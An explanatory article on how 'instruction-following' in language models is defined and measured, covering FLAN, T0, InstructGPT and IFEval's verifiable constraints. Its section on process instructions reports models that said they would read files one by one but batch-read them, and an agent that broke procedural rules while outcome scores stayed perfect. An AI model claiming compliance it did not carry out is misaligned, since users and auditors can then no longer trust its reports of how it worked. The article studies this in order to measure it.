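# Instruction-following as compliance with constraints on output, separate from knowledge

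## What an instruction to a language model contains

Instruction-following is the ability of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do what a prompt tells it to do. Developers and researchers do not all mean the same thing by the term. Some apply it to any task put into words, such as translating a sentence or summarising an article. Others apply it only to obeying a limit on one aspect of the output, such as its length, its format or the words it may use. In this narrower sense, a model can follow an instruction perfectly and still get the answer wrong. Whether it makes sense to separate following an instruction from answering correctly depends first on what an instruction contains.

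### How a text predictor comes to take instructions

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build such models. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network and, when it makes mistakes, adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units). This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, they refine the base model, either by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs and penalises undesired ones.

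A base model is awkward to use because it may well follow a trivia question with another one, as a quiz sheet would, instead of answering it. Instruction tuning is the post-training step that addresses this. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each to turn the examples into plain-language requests. An English sentence with its French translation became the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", with "Le chien court." as the target output. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole mixture.

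Wei and colleagues tested the tuned model zero-shot, which means that the prompt describes the task but contains no solved examples of it. A few-shot prompt contains a handful. They added a stricter condition by keeping every dataset of the tested type out of the tuning data, so a model tested on translation had not been tuned on any translation data. Most prompts that ordinary users type into a chatbot are zero-shot in the basic sense, since few people include solved examples.

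Knowledge and instruction-following are hard to separate in question answering, though it is partly true that pretraining supplies the first and instruction tuning the second. Wei and colleagues found instruction tuning very effective on question answering, including questions that a model has to answer from memory, even though they had kept datasets of that type out of the tuning. The model presumably had most of the facts before tuning, so a score on a knowledge test depends partly on whether the model treats the prompt as a question.

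### One prompt, taken apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, with a rule for scoring the responses, for comparing models. The best-known benchmark for the narrower sense of instruction-following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues built at Google and describe in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). One example prompt in the paper begins, "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" This is the request, the part of a prompt that gives the task or question. The next sentence lists three keys that the response should include, which are name, location and year. The instruction after that, "Use less than 487 words", is a constraint. It limits one aspect of the response and would fit just as well after a question about tennis or a request for a cover letter.

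Only the word limit counts towards the score. Zhou and colleagues set it in italics to mark it as verifiable, meaning that a short deterministic program, called a checker, can decide whether a response obeys it. A later study of the same benchmark, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), divides each test case into the prompt, an evaluation function and the settings for that function. For the ice rink question, the function counts words, and the settings are a relation ("less than") and a number (487). The checker returns a pass if the count is 486 or lower and a fail otherwise, without using any information about ice. Changing the number creates a new test case, and IFEval's full list of prompts includes the same question with a limit of 150 words.

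Zhou and colleagues also print a response, which names John Gamgee, London, England, and 1876. It is eleven words long, counting numerals, so it is well under the 487-word limit and passes. It is unclear how much this pass shows, because giving a man, a place and a year rarely takes 487 words, and a model that ignored the prompt's last sentence would almost certainly pass too.

The sentence about the three keys is harder to classify. It constrains how the output should look, but it also widens the question by asking where and when. A program could check part of it by searching for "Name", "Location" and "Year", since required keywords are one of IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Zhou and colleagues attached no such check to this prompt, so a response containing only "John Gamgee" would get the same score as a complete one.

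*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), for example, formally divides an instruction *q* into a task description *x* and a set *C* of constraints *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ. A model follows the instruction if its output *y* satisfies every constraint in *C*. This definition doesn't test whether the output is factually correct, so a response that credits the ice rink to the wrong person in twenty words still follows the instruction. The notation also doesn't specify whether the three keys belong in *x* or *C*. The benchmark's writer has to decide, and the decision affects the score.

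In this literature, "instruction" can mean the whole of *q*, only *x*, or only one member of *C*. Wei and colleagues use it for the description of a task. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, use it for a constraint added to a base question, and Zhou and colleagues call their constraints "verifiable instructions". The terms "request" and "constraint" avoid the confusion. Compliance here means satisfying the stated constraints, whatever the quality or truth of the answer.

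### Four outcomes

A response to the ice-rink prompt can name the right or wrong builder and, independently, meet or break the length limit, so there are four possible outcomes. A response that breaks a limit of 487 words would be hard to fit in a table, so suppose the prompt asks for fewer than ten words. The responses below are invented, and all of them include the three keys.

| | Constraint met | Constraint broken |
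|---|---|---|
| Answer right | Name: John Gamgee. Location: London. Year: 1876. | Name: John Gamgee, who had patented the freezing process. Location: London. Year: 1876. |
| Answer wrong | Name: Thomas Edison. Location: New York. Year: 1901. | Name: Thomas Edison, who also worked on light bulbs. Location: New York. Year: 1901. |

A knowledge test compares the response with an answer key, so it separates the upper row from the lower and gives both Gamgee responses full marks, regardless of length. The checker separates the left column from the right, so it passes both short responses, including the Edison one. Users want the response in the upper left cell, and identifying it takes both tests.

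Separate scores for correct answers and met constraints don't show how often a response achieves both. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and meets the constraint in 70% of its responses. The share of responses that do both could range from 40% (70 + 70 − 100), if the successes overlap as little as possible, to 70%, if they always coincide. If the two were independent, the share would be about 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Finding the actual share requires scoring both the answer and the constraint on each response.

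Checking whether the answer is correct is harder than checking its word count, even for a question this simple. Henry Kirk opened the Glaciarium, a skating hall in London, in the 1840s. Its surface was synthetic and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, contained hog's lard. Gamgee opened a rink in Chelsea in 1876 in which refrigerated pipes froze real water. If "artificial ice" includes imitation ice, the answer is Kirk; if it means water frozen by a machine, the answer is Gamgee. The city is London in both cases. Whoever writes the answer key has to choose one meaning, and much of the appeal of verifiable constraints such as word counts is that they don't require this kind of choice.

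Many of IFEval's requests, such as those for poems, cover letters and startup pitches, have no right answer. One begins "Hallucinate a resume for a glass artist in Adelaide". For these, the rows of the table would have to represent good and bad responses instead of true and false ones. Another prompt is a request for the timetable of the next train to London in fewer than six sentences. A model with no access to timetables cannot know the answer, but a one-sentence apology meets the constraint and would be scored as compliant.

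### Programs and judges

A short program cannot measure response quality, meaning how well a response answers the request. People can rate it, but Zhou and colleagues object that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's responses. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, says that automated grading, often by an LLM, is increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities.

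Stolfo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge how well responses met a request, apart from any constraint on them. They gave it only the request and had it write five yes/no questions about what a good response would contain. For an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency, one question was whether the essay explained the political, social and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, and the quality score was the share of yes answers. GPT-4o never saw the constraint, so the score did not directly measure whether a response obeyed it. The constraint could still affect the score indirectly, because a response that obeys a tight word limit has less room to cover the political climate.

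Judges also grade constraints that no simple program can decide, such as a request to "write with a funny tone", an example from Zhou and colleagues that has no clear standard to program. In the benchmark from *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), code checks the formatting, lexical and syntactic constraints, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scores the semantic and the business or legal ones from 1 to 10. The benchmark then converts every score to a pass or a fail. Other benchmarks mostly use one method. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) surveys the field and reports that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use judges to rate or compare responses, whereas IFEval and its successors use programs to check explicit constraints.

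Judges make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2023 that a weak evaluator gives misleading results, and better models have not solved the problem. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, Google's Gemma-4-31b, with human annotators and reported an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean no errors by the annotators' standard. A checker also gets some unusual cases wrong, but it always gives the same verdict on the same response.

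Researchers can use a program to score compliance and an answer key or a judge to score the answer. Separate scores do not by themselves show that obeying a constraint and knowing the answer are separate abilities. A child's height and weight are also measured separately, but both increase largely because the child is growing.

The reply depends partly on what counts as following an instruction. On the broad view, which fits the work of Wei and colleagues, it means performing any task described in words, so naming Gamgee is part of following the ice-rink prompt. Stolfo and colleagues take the narrow view, that it means satisfying constraints that could be attached to many different requests, and they say this definition "decouples" the ability from factual knowledge. Goldstein and colleagues hold the joint view, that a model must both satisfy the constraints and perform the task, so only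 the upper left cell of the table counts as success.

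## The broad view: doing any task described in words

The broad view developed in 2021 and early 2022, in three papers on making language models useful to people who simply type what they want. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights), did well when the prompt contained a few solved examples and much worse when the prompt only described the task. Wei and colleagues suspected that bare descriptions differed too much from the text GPT-3 was pretrained on. They proposed training a model on such descriptions and expected that "the LM will learn to follow instructions and do so even for unseen tasks".

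### Three models

Wei and colleagues called their tuned model FLAN. It started as LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word. They sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for instance by requesting a film review when the dataset's own task was to label reviews as positive or negative. If a task had a fixed set of answers, they listed these at the end of the prompt after the word "OPTIONS", because a model that writes free text can phrase an answer such as "yes" in many ways.

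For each cluster of tasks, the researchers tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT on all the other clusters, then compared its answers on the held-out tasks with each dataset's answer key. The copy tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was also tuned without paraphrase data, since the two tasks are so similar. Using the template that had worked best on a separate development set, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt.

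Training on many tasks might have produced this gain even without the instructions, so Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs" followed by "Le chien court." The other was trained with the names of the task and dataset in front of each input. All the scores below come from tests on held-out clusters with ordinary instructions. Closed-book questions are ones a model has to answer from memory.

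| What the training prompts contained | Average over four clusters | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in plain language | 55.2 | 56.6 |
| Name of the task and dataset | 46.6 | 44.8 |
| Input only | 37.3 | 25.5 |

All three versions trained on the same examples, but the one whose examples included written instructions did far better on new instructions. This is the best evidence in the paper that FLAN learned something about instructions themselves. But models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after tuning, and on seven tasks that are mostly about finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three.

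Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) presented T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, a month after FLAN in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They asked outside researchers to write prompts and encouraged variety. In one prompt for detecting paraphrases, the writer posed as an administrator of the website Quora who wanted to know whether two questions could be merged. They trained a single model with four types of task held out, rather than tuning a new copy for each test. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Sanh and colleagues were more careful than Wei and colleagues about explaining why prompts help. They said they were agnostic, and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks.

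FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked mainly from prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning to push it towards the outputs that people ranked highest. Most of these prompts had no answer key, so human raters judged whether a response followed the instruction.

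About 40 contractors gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered a set of yes/no questions about it. One question was whether the response failed to follow "the correct instruction / task", and another was whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues therefore recorded compliance with constraints separately, but as one of a dozen details. Their main measure was which of two responses a rater preferred.

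The raters' guidelines defined a helpful response as one that followed the user's intention, which included answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. If a prompt asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response would point out that she didn't. Following instructions in this sense depends on knowledge, since a model that has the facts wrong cannot correct the user. It also has to be assessed by judgement, and the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

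Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and InstructGPT beat those versions 78% and 79% of the time. They attribute this partly to the datasets' content. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts, while around 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

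### Why the broad sense comes naturally

These customers mostly wanted a task done, such as writing a story, listing ideas or answering a question. ChatGPT users seem similar. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, 49% of messages seek information or advice and another 40% request a task such as drafting a document. If someone asks for a letter to be translated and gets unrelated text of the right length, it would be odd to say that the model followed their instruction.

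The prompts behind InstructGPT provide a stronger argument for the broad view. Ouyang and colleagues found explicit constraints (apart from a few about safety) in roughly 26% of the prompts they used to train their model of human preferences. Most of the others presumably contained nothing to obey except the request itself. If following instructions meant only satisfying constraints, a user who typed "Write a story about a wise frog" would have given no instruction, and few people would accept that.

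Some of the explicit constraints also depend on knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request to list ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The decade and setting limit the output, but a model can respect them only if it knows enough about old films. On the broad view, this case needs no special treatment, because all that matters is whether the model produces the list.

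One objection to the broad view is that it departs from ordinary speech. If a new employee can't find a file because nobody has said where it is, the manager wouldn't normally call that disobedience. People distinguish between failing to do what they were told and refusing or neglecting to do it. The broad view groups these together, which is reasonable for a customer who just wants the file but less helpful to a developer who has to decide what to fix.

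### What a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose a model gets the ice-rink question wrong. It may name Thomas Edison because it doesn't know who built the rink. It may also misread the task and explain how rinks work, or ignore the task and produce another quiz question. Each answer scores zero on task accuracy, but the developer would need to add knowledge to fix the first and change how the model treats prompts to fix the other two.

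Wei and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, show how large the confusion can be. These are their scores on one version of it:

| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT (untuned) | none | 18.4% |
| LaMDA-PT (untuned) | 10 | 55.1% |
| FLAN | none | 55.0% |
| FLAN | 16 | 57.2% |

Out of every 1,000 trivia questions, the untuned model gets 184 right without examples and 551 right with ten solved examples. At least 367 questions (551 − 184) must therefore have gone from wrong to right, which is 45% of the original 816 errors. Lack of knowledge can't explain those errors, because the examples are other questions with their answers, which show what kind of output to produce but hardly ever supply the fact that the new question needs. Some of the errors may even have been correct answers marked wrong, since the scoring required an exact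 match with the key and a correct name inside a longer sentence could fail.

The other 449 errors are harder to interpret, because they may be real gaps in knowledge, or a better prompt might have recovered some of them. Sixteen examples raised FLAN's score by only about two points, which suggests that it already treated the prompts as questions to answer and that the errors are more likely gaps in knowledge. This inference depends on all four rows of the table and could not be made from the 18.4% or FLAN's 55.0% alone.

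Sometimes the instruction itself causes the errors. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely ending for a passage, T0's median score was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and rose to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed them. The model and the passages were the same, so the lower score understated what T0 could do.

Guessing is another complication in tasks with a short list of allowed answers. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested T0 on a large collection of classification tasks. It got 34.03% right, while picking at random from the allowed labels would get 42.65%. T0's score was this low partly because only 64.61% of its outputs were allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its accuracy rose to 51.31%.

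Some of the 17 points T0 gained from the restriction may reflect knowledge it already had, but most of the gain could be luck. About 35 in every 100 outputs had been outside the allowed labels. If the restriction left the other outputs alone, it made about 17 of those 35 correct, or 49%. Random choice would have got around 43% of them right if they were typical of the whole collection.

### Right answers are ambiguous too

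A model can also succeed at a task when the instruction has little effect on its answers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference. Some of their prompts described the task properly, for example by asking whether one could infer the second sentence from the first. Others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and others were misleading, such as one that asked whether the text was sports news. A model that followed a misleading prompt should do badly, because it would be judging whether the text was about sport when the correct answers depend on inference.

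Without solved examples, a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 did about as well with the misleading prompts as with the proper ones. When a prompt asked about sports news and the model gave the correct inference answer, it had in effect ignored the instruction, which raised its task accuracy. T0++, a version trained on more datasets, was the only model whose zero-shot scores differed significantly across all the kinds of prompt. Even T0++ did better with the bad prompts than Webson and Pavlick thought it should. Webson also worked on T0, which may be partly why the T0 paper was so cautious about what prompts do.

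Kung and Peng trained models on task definitions stripped of everything but the list of allowed labels, or on no definition at all for tasks without labels. These models did almost as well as models trained on the full text. In *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023), Yin, Vig and colleagues found that they could delete 60% of the words and word fragments in task definitions without lowering performance, and that only the parts describing the output mattered much.

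This seems to contradict the FLAN experiment, in which removing the instructions lowered the score by 18 points. The results may differ because Kung and Peng left two solved examples in the prompt, from which a model could work out the task, while FLAN's tests had none. Kung and Peng also found an exception in Alpaca, a model trained on a wide range of user-style instructions. Its score on tasks that require free writing fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions at test time, so it was evidently using them.

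All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the results don't show that today's models ignore instructions. The measure is still flawed, because a model would give the same correct answer to a familiar kind of question whether it followed the instruction or just did the usual thing. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) make this point about FLAN and T0 in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. To separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to follow instructions, they give models the same questions with an instruction to answer wrongly.

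IFEval, the best-known benchmark for the narrow view, starts from the broad one. In their opening paragraph, Zhou and colleagues describe following instructions as a key capability of language models and equate instructions with "zero-shot prompts", citing the FLAN and T0 papers. A zero-shot prompt can be for any task, including translating a text or naming the person who built an ice rink. A page later, they limit IFEval to constraints that a program can check. Benchmarks of this kind are now standard in model evaluation, according to *ComplexIF* (2026), and developers also use them as a training signal.

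## The narrow view: a constraint on one aspect of the output

IFEval covers only constraints that a program can check, but Zhou and colleagues did not redefine instruction-following to match. Stolfo and colleagues narrowed the definition in October 2024. They acknowledge that other researchers use the term for the ability to answer any zero-shot query, but they define an instruction as "a constraint applied to a particular aspect of the model's output". Such constraints are self-contained and modular, and they can accompany many different requests. They don't argue that the broad sense is mistaken, but the narrow one suited their study, which needed pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a given constraint.

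### What the definition rules out

They don't explain the conditions one by one, but on a natural reading each of them excludes something.

On the narrow view, a constraint must concern one aspect of the output. "Answer using at most three sentences" is a constraint because it limits the length and leaves everything else open. "Translate this sentence into French" counts as a request, since it determines nearly every word of the response.

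A self-contained constraint makes clear what it requires without the rest of the prompt. "Do not include the word *AI* in the answer" is an example. One of IFEval's 25 constraint types is not self-contained, because it requires the model to repeat the request word for word before answering, and nobody can judge the result without knowing the request. This type is still modular, since any request can be repeated.

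To be modular, a constraint has to make sense with many requests. An instruction to wrap the entire response in double quotation marks would work for a poem, a cover letter or the ice-rink question. Another IFEval instruction type allows only three responses: "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." and "My answer is maybe." That works for "Is Paris in France?" but not for "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" Stolfo and colleagues still include it in their list of format constraints, so they apply the condition loosely.

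Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, define modularity mathematically. They call a model *f* compliant if, for every query *x* and every verifiable instruction *i*, a verifier returns "true" for the model's output on *i* and *x* joined. A single failure makes a model non-compliant, so in practice they report the share of outputs that pass. The definition also assumes that every instruction can sensibly go with every query.

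Stolfo and colleagues study three types of constraint:

- Format constraints govern how the output looks, such as "Provide the answer in JSON format" (JSON is a standard layout for data).
- Length constraints limit its size, such as a maximum of three sentences.
- Word-specific constraints require or forbid particular words or phrases.

To get requests without constraints, they had GPT-4o strip the constraints out of IFEval's prompts. The example they gave it asked for a travel itinerary for Japan "in a Shakespearean style" and without commas. Only the comma ban was on the list of things to remove, so the stripped request still asked for Shakespearean style. But style is one aspect of the output and could apply equally to a cover letter, so it is a constraint by their own definition. It presumably stayed in the request because IFEval has no checker for it. In practice, the line between request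 and constraint partly depends on what a program can check.

### Where the definition came from

Stolfo and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 for their definition. All three use constraints of this kind, but none defines instruction-following this way.

The earliest is *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (2023), by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (a different Zhou from the one behind IFEval). It deals with producing text that has chosen properties, such as a certain keyword or a positive tone. Most earlier methods enforced these properties by intervening in how the software picked each word. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues put them in the prompt instead. They took ordinary sentences, used software to identify constraints each one already satisfied, and wrote those constraints up as instructions. For example, a twelve-word sentence could be the target output for an instruction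 to write between 10 and 15 words. They made a million training pairs for each of five kinds of constraint (keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length) and fine-tuned T0 on them.

This showed that a model could learn many different constraints from plain descriptions. In most of the training data the request was just "Write something", which has no right or wrong answer. But Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also attached constraints to real tasks, such as requiring the keyword "distance" in a paraphrase of a question about how far the earth is from the sun. Their constraints on meaning included the topic of the text, which goes well beyond format, length and wording. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) had already distinguished controlling text from following instructions in general a year earlier.

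Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave evidence in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* that constraints were worth testing separately. In one test, a model had to continue a sentence with an exact number of words, from two to ten, and end on a given word. Without solved examples, ChatGPT got the count right 41% of the time, the last word right 74% of the time, and both right 36% of the time. A fine-tuned version of the much older GPT-2 got the count right 64% of the time. Yet ChatGPT wrote more fluent and coherent stories than GPT-2 did. These results describe the ChatGPT of 2023, but they show that a model can write well and still count words badly. Sun and colleagues didn't try to exclude knowledge, though. Another of their tasks was to explain the correct answer to a question, and they scored the explanation by how much it helped a second model to answer.

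IFEval contributed the checkers and defined verifiable instructions as those "amenable to objective verification of compliance". This definition doesn't exclude instructions that require knowledge. For example, a program can check the answer to "Work out 17 × 23" by looking for 391. Zhou and colleagues wanted scores that other people could reproduce, and the 25 types of instruction they chose happen to require hardly any facts about the subject of the request. Stolfo and colleagues introduced the claim that following instructions is separate from factual knowledge. More recent work often uses the narrow view without comment. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), for example, defines the goal as a response that passes a verification function for every constraint.

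### The decoupling argument

Stolfo and colleagues say their definition "decouples" a model's ability to follow instructions from its knowledge and its skills in particular fields. They give no argument for this, but the way checkers work suggests one. Let *v*(*c*, *y*) be the checker's verdict, pass or fail, on constraint *c* and response *y*.

1. The compliance score depends only on *v*(*c*, *y*).
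2. Neither the request nor the facts about its subject are inputs to *v*.
3. Two responses therefore get the same verdict if they are alike in the respect that *c* concerns.
4. So replacing a true answer with a false one of the same form leaves the score unchanged.

This is why the short responses naming John Gamgee and Thomas Edison both passed the limit of fewer than ten words.

The scoring code that Google Research (2024) released for IFEval fits the second step. It runs each check on the response alone, using the prompt only when the prompt is one of the constraint's settings, as when the model has to repeat the request. Empty responses always fail, but other responses can pass without answering the question. For example, the single word "banana" satisfies a ban on commas whatever the question was.

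The argument depends on a checker, so it covers fewer cases than the definition. *Replay Failures as Successes* distinguishes hard constraints, which code can verify, from soft ones such as style or coherence, which require an LLM judge. The judge learned many facts in training, and it might well mark a response down for coherence because the history in it is muddled. "Write with a funny tone" limits one aspect of the output and suits many requests, so it fits the definition of Stolfo and colleagues, but the argument doesn't apply to it.

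Scoring the response alone also doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction, since it may have written that way anyway. When Stolfo and colleagues left format constraints out of the prompts, the models still satisfied about 10% of them, for example by happening to write a sentence without commas. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, looked for the same effect in coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. They identified the rules that went against what models tend to do unprompted. All twelve models did worse on these than on the rules as a whole, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

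### Four meanings of "decoupled"

The argument's conclusion is about a score, but the sentence from Stolfo and colleagues is about an ability. At least four different claims could go under the word "decoupled":

| Where | Claim | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| In scoring | The compliance score doesn't depend on whether the answer is true | A different score for a false answer of the same form |
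| Across models | How much a model knows says nothing about how well it complies | Knowledge and compliance scores that rise together |
| Within one answer | Meeting the constraint and getting the answer right don't affect each other | More wrong answers once a constraint is added |
| Inside the network | The model handles the constraint separately from the request | No way to change how it handles one without disturbing the other |

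The argument proves only the claim about scoring. Imagine ten models that rank in the same order by knowledge as by compliance. One of them answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly when it can write as it likes, but only 60 when it has to write in capitals. Researchers examine its network and find nothing that handles capital letters without also handling facts. The other three claims are false in this case, but every step of the argument still holds because the checker for capitals takes the same inputs as before, so the argument can't prove those claims.

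Real models may be different, and finding out takes experiments. Stolfo and colleagues don't seem to believe that the two are separate within one answer. They expected constraints to make responses less comprehensive, and their quality scores did fall when they added constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) also reports that models can do worse at a task under constraints that leave its goal unchanged. The steering experiments in the same paper by Stolfo and colleagues are better evidence about the inside of the network than their definition is.

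The claim about scoring is modest but useful. Breaking a three-sentence limit, unlike answering a trivia question wrongly, is clearly a failure to do what the prompt said, though the cause may be unclear. A model that is unsure who built the ice rink might hedge for five sentences, breaking the limit because of a gap in knowledge.

### Constraints that touch the content

Stolfo and colleagues count "the answer should be in German" as a format constraint. They concede in a footnote that language isn't strictly a matter of format, but argue that it changes the surface of a response "without affecting the underlying content". This claim can be tested. *MultiLoKo* (2025) looked at the questions that a model answered correctly in either the question's local language or English, and found that even the best models answered fewer than half of them correctly in both. In *Language Models' Factuality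 Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model correctly identified Rashed Al Shashai as being from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but consistently failed when asked in English or Swahili.

These studies don't refute the footnote, because they changed the language of the question as well. If the question stays in English and only the answer has to be in Punjabi, a model might recall the fact as usual and translate it. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. Still, the results make it risky to assume that the choice of language affects only how an answer is worded. More obviously, a language constraint also requires knowledge of the language itself. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about videos, classes output language as style, along with tone and persona, and uses "format" only for mechanical matters such as length and capital letters.

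Word-specific constraints are harder to separate from knowledge. "Never use the word ___ in a response" looks modular only because the word is left blank. Robinette and colleagues filled the blank with "green". They paired the ban with "What is gene therapy?", where it is easy to obey, and with "What color is grass on a sunny day?", where it rules out the obvious answer. A model could comply by replying that grass is the colour of emeralds, which takes slightly more knowledge than the plain answer. A model that had wrongly learned that grass is blue would comply just by giving its usual answer.

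The last step of the decoupling argument fails here. Replacing the true answer "Green" with the false answer "Blue", which is equally short and plain, changes the verdict from fail to pass. The checker still has no information about grass, but the two responses differ in the property that the constraint tests, so the third step no longer applies to them and the wrong answer scores higher.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how likely a model was to begin its answer with a certain word, such as "Paris", and then banned the word. The model's inclination to use the word largely persisted, and the ban worked less well the stronger that inclination had been. If a model is inclined to say "Paris" because it knows the capital of France, then knowing the answer makes the constraint harder to obey.

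The effect has limits, since even a small model can usually find another way to say something when certain words are forbidden. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played a version of the party game Taboo, in which they had to describe a target word without using any word on a list. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, avoided breaking the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list, and in 91.2% when the prompt included it.

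### Instructions about process

Some instructions are about how the model should do a task. An auditor might tell an AI system to read each file individually, without scripts or other shortcuts. This instruction is self-contained, it would suit any task that involves files, and a program could check it. However, following it may leave no trace in the text the model produces.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) distinguishes two records of a session: the text *y* that the user reads and the log *b* of the tools that the system used. Suppose one system opens fifty files one at a time, another loads them all in a single batch, and both write the same report. Any function of *y* alone gives both systems the same verdict, so if the instruction required one of these methods, the verdict must be wrong for one system. Better judges or prompts can't fix this, because the missing information is in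 *b*.

Shin proves a more general version of this result, but the text can still be informative. A system that skims may miss errors that a careful reader would have reported. LLM judges that read only the text sorted Shin's sessions into three categories with an average accuracy of 40–53%, which is better than the 33% expected from guessing but not accurate enough for an audit.

Batch reading was a common shortcut. Shin tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and with a neutral prompt, none of them read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read them individually in all ten of its sessions, yet never did. But when the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time.

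Shin describes this as the first benchmark to measure whether AI systems follow a user's procedure. But *OctoBench* (2026) came out some months earlier and judged coding agents on the full record of what they did. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also checked procedure, using 58 customer-service sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score for the outcome. In 48 of them, the model had broken at least one rule about how to work. One rule was to use a calculator tool for arithmetic, but in one case the model wrote that $248 + $259 = $507 without using it. The sum is correct, so testing the answer or its format would not reveal the violation.

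Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are an intermediate case. *ReasonIF* (2025) placed constraints on the working and found that models often broke them while seeming to follow instructions in the main response. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, exceeded a word limit in its reasoning but still answered correctly. An ordinary checker can detect this if it receives the reasoning as well as the answer.

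The same remedy works for tool use. Huang and colleagues judge each rule on evidence from the whole run, including logs and changes to files, although most of their verdicts involve an LLM judge. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) uses one checklist for constraints on the process and another for whether the finished software does what the user wanted. Process instructions are therefore a problem for the phrase "the model's output" in the definition more than for the decoupling argument, which works equally well with *b* in place of *y*. For example, a program that checks the log would pass a system that opened all fifty files one by one but misread them all.

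## How IFEval turns the narrow view into a score

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval because they saw problems with both of the usual ways to grade instruction-following, human raters and LLM judges. They objected that human raters are expensive and interpret the same instruction differently. Given one of their examples, "generate detailed reasoning processes but do not overexplain", one rater might want five steps of working and another two. A laboratory that repeated the test with new raters could therefore get a different score for the same responses.

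An LLM judge is faster and cheaper, but its errors become errors in the score, and Zhou and colleagues point out that its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct. For example, a judge that miscounts words could fail a response that keeps to its word limit.

Zhou and colleagues therefore used only constraints that a program can check. They concede that even these have borderline cases, so IFEval has both a strict and a loose way of checking.

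### The 25 types of constraint

The 25 types fall into nine groups. The examples below come from IFEval's prompts, mostly in shortened form.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "sneaker" at least 10 times |
| Language | 1 | Answer "Are hamburgers sandwiches?" only in Kannada |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 1,200 words on Sunni and Shi'a Muslims |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.P.S" |
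| Detectable format | 6 | Put the title in double angle brackets |
| Combination | 2 | Write two cover letters, separated by six asterisks |
| Change of case | 3 | Write about Martin Van Buren's presidency without capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with "Is there anything else I can help with?" |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

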